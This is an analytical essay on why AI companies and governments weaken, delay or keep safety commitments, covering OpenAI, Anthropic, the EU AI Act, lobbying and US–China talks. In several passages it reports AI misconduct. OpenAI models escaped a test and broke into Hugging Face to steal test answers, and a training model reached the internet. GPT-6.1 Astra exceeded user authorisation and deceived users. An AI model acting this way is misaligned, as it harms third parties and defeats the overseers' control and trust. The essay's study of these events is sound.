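The second promise came in July 2023, when OpenAI said it would dedicate, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI much smarter than people. It set up a Superalignment team to lead the work. Within a year the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI said it disbanded the team to integrate the work more deeply across its research.

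That is a reasonable way to organise safety work, but it doesn't explain the missing computers. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would be only 2% of the total if that total grew tenfold. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still keep its promise, but it does not appear to have published figures that would show whether it is doing so. Time inconsistency fits this case well, because computers promised to safety research can also serve paying customers or train the next model, and those uses became more valuable over time.

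OpenAI does now use a lot of computing power for another form of safety work, monitoring its models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the model activity it covers. Monitoring helps keep today's models under control, but it does not replace research on how to control much stronger ones.

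The third document, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The 2023 version had no such exception. OpenAI's reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk its own model adds to what already exists. Suppose a rival's unprotected model has created a 10% chance of a disaster, and an unprotected OpenAI model would raise it to 11%. Strict safeguards at OpenAI would then reduce the chance by only one percentage point.

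But every developer can say this about the others. If five of them do, together they add five points, and the least careful company has set the standard for all. OpenAI limited the exception by promising to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. The public announcement is the most useful condition because it makes it harder to lower the safeguards quietly, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the others.

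### Anthropic and the promise to pause alone

Anthropic has rewritten its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, several times. The promise to pause even if other developers do not has changed more than almost any other part.

| Version | What Anthropic promised about pausing alone |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause training if safeguards fell behind, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state's reckless AI project |
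| 2.0, October 2024 | Not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, though it might lower them if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a note that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit |

About six months before OpenAI, Anthropic had an exception to its safety commitments that applied if rivals were careless. Its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic instead recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry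 and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay don't cover the most likely case, in which it is roughly level with rivals whose safeguards are weak. For that case it promises openness instead, and must state in its regular Risk Reports how high the risk is. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if rivals' weak safeguards are a major part of the argument for going ahead.

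Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests had been less decisive than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A pause by one careful developer could also make the world less safe if careless ones then set the pace. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

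In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many critics concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls complaining to Anthropic employees that the company was pushing AI capabilities forward. The critic says they replied more than a dozen times that the scaling policy was a firm commitment, unlike vaguer promises. People who believed them have good reason to feel misled.

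There is also a good case that the rewrite was an honest correction. Anthropic made the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. It could have kept the promise and quietly defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. Anthropic had also learned that the tests were ambiguous and that governments had failed to act, though in 2023 it had hoped they would be helping by the time the hardest safeguards were due.

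Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and a promise to pause alone is valuable mainly because rivals might not pause. The change therefore looks like time inconsistency where it concerns competition, although it looks like a correction where it concerns measurement.

Some smaller changes resemble Challenger more. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had missed its three-month deadline for a round of evaluations by three days, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed their security standard so that they no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic disclosed both changes, and argued that the longer interval would prevent rushed tests. Each change is defensible, as most of NASA's decisions about the O-rings were. The danger comes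 from changing the rule every time practice falls short of it. Anthropic did the opposite when it could not tell whether its models had crossed the danger threshold for biology, and applied the stricter safeguards.

### Restraint that cost something

Both companies held back in 2026, even though they had weakened their promises to do so.

| Decision | Recent incident | Private evidence | Time given up |
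|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows work on Astra, August | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Tests of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks of some training, and longer for its largest run |
| OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its strongest models, 20 September | A model in training got onto the internet | Alerts from internal monitoring | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Both of the above | Alignment tests | About seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra |
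| Anthropic delays pretraining, 30 November | None, according to Anthropic | Internal safety and security work | At least six weeks |

A written framework clearly mattered in August, when OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger safeguards.

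On 20 September a different model, which was supposed to be working offline, exploited a flaw in the network settings and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August the company had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. Detection worked well, but the response seems to have been slower than OpenAI's own standard. The company has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, but people still have to give that order.

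GPT-6.1 Astra failed for a different reason. It exceeded what users had authorised, and it deceived them about what it had done more often than its predecessor did. By shelving it, OpenAI missed an October launch but did not lose the whole investment, because it expected to train later GPT-6 models on the same base, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). OpenAI was also under intense outside pressure. Florida was asking a court to bar it from developing new models without more safeguards, and it was about to apologise to Australia for unauthorised access to government websites, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). It is impossible to say whether the alignment tests would have been enough to stop the release without that pressure.

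Anthropic's delay of its next model is the best evidence that a company can act before an accident forces it to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the model's pretraining from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Dario Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if safety work was not far enough along by January. But the Hugging Face break-in had already influenced him. In September, Amodei (2026) urged every frontier developer in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to act as if the break-in had happened to them.

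Amodei called six weeks a substantial concession because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month gap. The delay looks smaller relative to the speed of progress. Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the company would still have made nearly 1.8 times as much progress that year as in a full year at the old pace. Investors were not alarmed. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though other news may have contributed.

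These decisions all followed a frightening incident somewhere in the industry, relied on evidence that outsiders could not see, and put no more than a few months' lead at risk. This fits the theory of time inconsistency. After an incident, courts, customers and staff are watching, so a company has more to lose by being careless and little to lose from a short delay. The decisions are therefore weak evidence of what either company would do if it needed to stop for a year while a careless rival caught up. They also come from only two companies in four months, and outsiders cannot count the times a company had similar evidence and carried on.

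Neither company has stopped releasing models altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This is again a promise to stop unilaterally, but this time it has no threshold or test. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out he was wrong.

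### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI has complained that it made its September pause without knowing whether rivals applied comparable standards, and it wants common rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. Embedded evaluators could supply some of that information. They could also discourage companies from breaking promises, because someone outside the company's control would notice, and they may notice problems that staff have come to accept.

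Anthropic committed itself to the idea in September 2026, shortly before it and other developers promised outside assessments in the White House accord. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can describe what kind of material Anthropic has removed and say publicly whether it agrees with the removals, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six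 METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have weaker rights; SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, each with a defined task. METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research tests whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire studies models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A fixed task makes a thorough study easier to finish, but an assessor who can look anywhere is more likely to find a problem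 the company did not think to ask about.

The security consultant Jacob Krell, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and rotate them. Rotation matters because evaluators who share an office with the staff for years may come to see as normal whatever the staff do. The published terms also allow evaluators to look and report, but do not allow them to stop a training run.

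METR's first results from Anthropic were still more informative than most outside assessments. In November it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. The error mattered because the February version of Anthropic's policy imposes extra duties once AI can compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic must then commission an outside review of any risk report from which it has removed important information.

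Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic told investors that it had met its definition of dramatic acceleration. The estimate may have prompted that statement, but Anthropic had already warned them about this before METR published.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The worry is legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up research would defeat the purpose of pacing. But without that evidence, the public has to trust METR on the central finding, and so do the rivals who might slow down if they could see how fast Anthropic was moving.

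## Why governments respond late or inconsistently

Governments can order the audits and pauses that AI companies now offer voluntarily. Officials have heard the same warnings as executives, and some share the worry. Yet governments have responded slowly and have sometimes contradicted what they did a few weeks earlier.

### Few companies, many voters

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $200 million each and spare 250 million adults $10 of harm each. The rule would prevent $2.5 billion of harm at a cost of $1 billion. But if a developer can cut the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points with $2 million of lobbying, it avoids an expected loss of $20 million, so it lobbies. If money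 buys influence at the same rate for everyone, an adult who gives $10 to support the rule can expect to gain only about five millionths of a dollar in return. The adults could outspend all five developers by giving 10 cents each, but each of them does better by letting the others pay.

More than 500 organisations lobbied the US government about AI in the first half of 2025, almost twice the number in 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). Between July and September, Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record, according to filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic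 y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These sums are still small for such large businesses. Anthropic took in enough revenue to cover its lobbying bill about every 16 minutes.

One aim of this spending is to prevent tougher regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Meanwhile, AP-NORC's poll report *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, and only 8% think it is developing too slowly. But people can hold that opinion and still vote on prices or immigration, so a politician may lose few votes by ignoring it.

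But lobbying alone is a weak explanation. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company's spending does not show that it changed any decision, or even which side of a bill it was on. Apple spent $3.1 million in the same quarter and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), and both have many interests besides AI. AI companies also disagree with each other. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, while Anthropic wants tighter limits on those sales. In 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped start a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in early 2026.

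The industry also lost its biggest fight in Congress, over a proposal to stop states enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives voted for the ban in May 2025, but forty state attorneys general objected, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Olson's theory can partly explain this defeat too, because state officials are a small group who stood to lose their own powers. In December 2025 President Trump instead ordered the justice department to challenge state AI laws in court.

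### One government, several missions

Critics will blame a security agency for an attack, a commerce department for lost business and a safety regulator for an accident. Officials therefore tend to see most clearly the danger they would be blamed for. The American government's main centre for testing frontier models belongs to the Commerce Department, which in 2025 replaced "Safety" in the centre's name with "Standards and Innovation".

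A single politician can face the same conflict. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After lawmakers amended it, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of leading developers asked the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it covered large models even in harmless uses and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. This was a reasonable criticism, but Newsom also had to consider an industry that brings California a great deal of money. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies more on disclosure and protects some whistleblowers.

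The federal government at first favoured speed. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to remove obstacles to AI, although Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* warned that the plan might not be able to free developers from state rules. Security concerns then led the government to intervene. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That month the government also used export controls to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns.

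On 14 September, during the public alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Trump called fears of AI catastrophe a "hoax". DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* links the remark to his wish to stay ahead of China. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Three days later he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI).

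Under the Accord, each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and sets up an internal team to check that the monitoring works. It also hires an outside auditor and has an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Trump called the agreement morally binding. The signatories accepted that turning these measures into law might eventually make sense, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but they took on no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government will not appoint the auditors and has set no common method for testing.

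Who chooses an auditor affects how truthfully the auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. The experimenters assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they inspected then polluted less. Under the Accord, an AI company can choose its own auditor, so it could pick a lenient one.

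On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. On 3 December its members agreed some deadlines with the six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies promised to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January, but they will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. If everyone keeps to this timetable, the companies will settle their own minimum standards just before the government is due to finish studying the risks.

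Trump's remarks in November were also mixed. At a summit in Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Afterwards he said he would accept "reasonable" rules, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). These positions are compatible if he means light national rules and no international body.

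The Trump administration's record is more coherent if its main goals are to stay ahead of China and to stop cyberattacks. On this reading, it used its legal powers against Fable because officials could describe a definite threat, and left loss of control, which is harder to demonstrate, to the companies. But its members disagree with each other. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, voiced differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over selling chips to China and then played them down, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Infobae reports. In Allison's terms, policy is partly the result of bargaining between these offices.

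### Europe moves its deadline

The European Union passed a general AI law in 2024. A large part of it was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but on 27 July an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed that part.

| Rules in the AI Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
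| High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers gave two practical reasons for the delay, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Member states were late in setting up enforcement authorities, and the harmonised standards, which tell a company how to show that it complies, were also late. Without these technical documents, a hospital supplier would have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means and risk a fine for guessing wrong. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought the original date practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner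 who proposed the delay, denied that the EU was backing down.

There was also a political reason. Since 2024, European leaders had been calling for a "simplification revolution" to help businesses compete (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Campaigners calculated that 69% of the European Commission's meetings on digital rules in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations (Soares, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, 2026). Businesses evidently had more access, but the standards would have been missing even without lobbying.

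The delay may have a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules cover systems already on the market only if their makers significantly change them. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, told Soares that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the law indefinitely. Companies therefore have a reason to launch risky products before that date. The need for updates may limit this loophole, since an AI product that nobody changes soon becomes obsolete.

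By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes to it are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only postponed the problem. The new dates are also fixed, so companies could face the same problem in 2027 if the standards are late again.

The delay matters less for catastrophic risks than it appeared from the headlines, because the rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates. Among other things, these rules require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They have applied to frontier developers since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026.

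### When waiting is sensible

Governments sometimes have good reason to regulate late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a government can easily change the course of a new technology but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is expensive. The EU's AI Act shows the risk of moving early. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and included no specific rules for general-purpose models. If lawmakers had passed that version quickly, it would not have specifically addressed the systems that now worry people most.

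Early rules can also protect established companies. A compliance bill of $5 million a year would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's. The EU's 2018 privacy law provides evidence of this effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% in the law's first week, and that the suppliers' market became 17% more concentrated.

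Lawmakers can reduce the cost of compliance for small firms by exempting them from some requirements. The Digital Omnibus eases paperwork for companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue, and SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to large developers. Cost is also a weaker objection to regulating frontier models, because a company with enough money to train one can also pay for the documentation.

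When evidence is limited, governments have a stronger reason to hold off on detailed technical rules than on collecting evidence. A government can hire people who can test models and require companies to report incidents, at little cost and without fixing any standard in law. If it postpones those steps along with the rules, it will know little more when the next deadline arrives. Waiting is also riskier when the possible harm is irreversible, because proof may not come until the harm has happened.

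### Exercise Cygnus

Governments also put off work even when no industry opposes it and no foreign rival makes it harder. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, Britain's three-day rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic. In the scenario, up to half the population fell ill and between 200,000 and 400,000 people died. The organisers concluded that the country's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Their 22 recommendations included more capacity in social care, but the government did not publish their report until October 2020.

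By June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, officials had completed only eight of the 22. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (2024) examined why and found that the government had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, and that a board responsible for readiness did not meet for a year. Responsibility was spread across a confusing number of bodies. Ministers heard too narrow a range of advice and did not challenge it enough. The official strategy, written in 2011, concentrated on flu.

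Completing the list might have helped less than it seems, since Covid-19 was not flu. It was also understandable to put leaving the EU first, because it had a fixed date and nobody could say when a pandemic would come. Cyert and March's companies likewise attend to one goal at a time. But a smaller British exercise in 2016, Alice, had dealt with a coronavirus and raised the need for quarantine and contact tracing, so the government had some warning about this kind of disease too.

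Political incentives encourage this neglect. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year and a health minister stays in office for two years. About 24 ministers in 25 will leave before anyone needs the preparations they paid for. Voters may not reward them for preparing. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) found that voters in American presidential elections rewarded the governing party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

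A minister who prepares for an AI catastrophe faces the same incentives and has less evidence to show the finance ministry. Ending all lobbying and reaching a treaty with every rival would therefore not be enough to make governments prepare. Regular public exercises could help, because a government is less likely to forget 22 recommendations if someone has to announce every year how many are complete. The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent body to scrutinise the country's readiness.

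### The security dilemma

Caution can look like weakness when a rival state is involved. A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another state less safe. The other responds in kind, and both can end up less secure. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

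AI that finds flaws in software fits the second condition well, because the same model can help to repair a power grid's computers or break into them, so a model that protects one country can threaten another. In November 2026 Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. Two months earlier China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had written that American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

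A simplified version of a model by the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson shows how suspicion can drive such a race. Suppose each of two states would spend 10 on military AI if it had no rival, and adds a fraction *r* of whatever its rival spends, where *r* rises with suspicion. Both settle at 10/(1 − *r*), so each spends 20 if *r* is 0.5 and 50 if *r* is 0.8. If *r* is 1, meaning each state matches its rival completely, spending never settles. Neither state in the model wants to attack, and a modest fall in suspicion saves both a lot.

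### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to answer with a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which could be a thousand times as powerful. In October the US Atomic Energy Commission asked for the view of its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer.

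All eight members who attended opposed a crash programme. They doubted the existing design would work and thought ordinary atomic bombs would be enough to deter an attack. Six wrote that the United States should never build the Super, which might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that the pledge would need no inspectors, because developing the bomb required a test that other countries could detect.

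The decision then passed to people with other responsibilities. The Atomic Energy Commission's five members split three to two against the crash programme. Senator Brien McMahon, who led the congressional committee on atomic energy, pressed President Truman to go ahead, and the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to get the bomb first. The secretary of state, Dean Acheson, reportedly asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. David Lilienthal, the commission's chair, wanted a review of American strategy before any decision.

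Truman met Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and told the commission to continue its work. He also ordered the review Lilienthal wanted, but it came after the decision it was meant to inform. The first American hydrogen device exploded in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some hydrogen fuel in August 1953, and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

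Historians still argue about whether Stalin would have matched American restraint on the hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet one, thought not. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Soviet physicists were already working on the hydrogen bomb in 1948. Truman never made the offer that Fermi and Rabi proposed, so nobody found out how Stalin would have responded.

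The physicist Herbert York, who had worked on the American bomb, argued instead in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 atomic weapons against about 120 Soviet ones, and York thought it could have started its own programme after detecting a Soviet test without ever being in serious danger. York wrote with hindsight, and Truman did not know how slow the Soviet work would be. But York distinguished two questions that were treated as one in Truman's brief meeting: whether a rival will hold back, and how much would be lost by waiting to see.

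That cost depends on how large the lead is and how quickly a country that falls behind can catch up. In September 2026, Trump put the American lead in AI at a year or more. If he is right, the United States could slow down for a few months and still be ahead. But he took the lead as a reason to keep going. A lead in AI may also be harder to recover than one in nuclear weapons if AI speeds up its own development. In 1950, the United States also had a deterrent that did not depend on winning the next race, and it is less clear that it has an equivalent in AI.

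### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The Chinese government was as suspicious of American calls for slower AI development as the American government had been of Soviet restraint. After Dario Amodei urged developers on 12 September to pace frontier development, the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A foreign ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering". The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei has long argued for keeping advanced chips from China. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, also thinks the warnings should be taken seriously but should not be an excuse to entrench American companies.

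Chinese officials acknowledge the danger. Their cyberspace regulator included loss of control in a safety framework in 2024 and expanded the scenario a year later to cover a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". But their immediate worries are different. Thorbecke notes in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that Chen's essay puts social stability first and cyberattacks second, and does not mention extinction.

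Two months later, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* went further. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The writer also complained that international talks on a single standard often take years, and blamed unnamed countries for destroying trust with export controls and exclusive clubs. The writer recommended that governments begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health.

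*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called an essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Other readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and the essay does not call for slower development. Starting with disaster relief could build trust between officials, but it would leave the most dangerous systems until last.

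Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The table compares the outcomes of those meetings with those of an earlier meeting between Xi and President Biden.

| Meeting | In writing | Only in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | |
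| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Closer cooperation on AI, which should stay under human control (Chinese account) | "Joint guardrails" (Trump); humans will take part in any military decision made with AI (Bessent) |

The US and Chinese governments both recorded their 2024 commitment, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. The military understanding of November 2026 covers far more decisions, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or what counts as a major military action.

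Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese officials thought divisions within Trump's administration were driving the new limits, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That gave them a reason to deal with Trump personally, but also made any American promise harder to rely on.

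The incident channel may prove the most useful result. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet confirming it. OpenAI's escaped agents broke into an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing could have mistaken the intrusion for an attack by the US government. A quick call could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed the explanation.

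## Why rivals who want to slow down struggle to agree

In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI developers publicly supported slowing down, but by early December the companies had not agreed on a common limit. Given that support and their understanding of the technology, they ought to find it easier to agree on a slower pace than two governments that are suspicious of each other.

### The attempt of 2026

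In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

In a statement published on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier developers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this acceleration, and that the world had no tools for pacing it deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

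The letter's 1,386 signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* used LinkedIn staff numbers to estimate early on that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Zvi found xAI's absence conspicuous.

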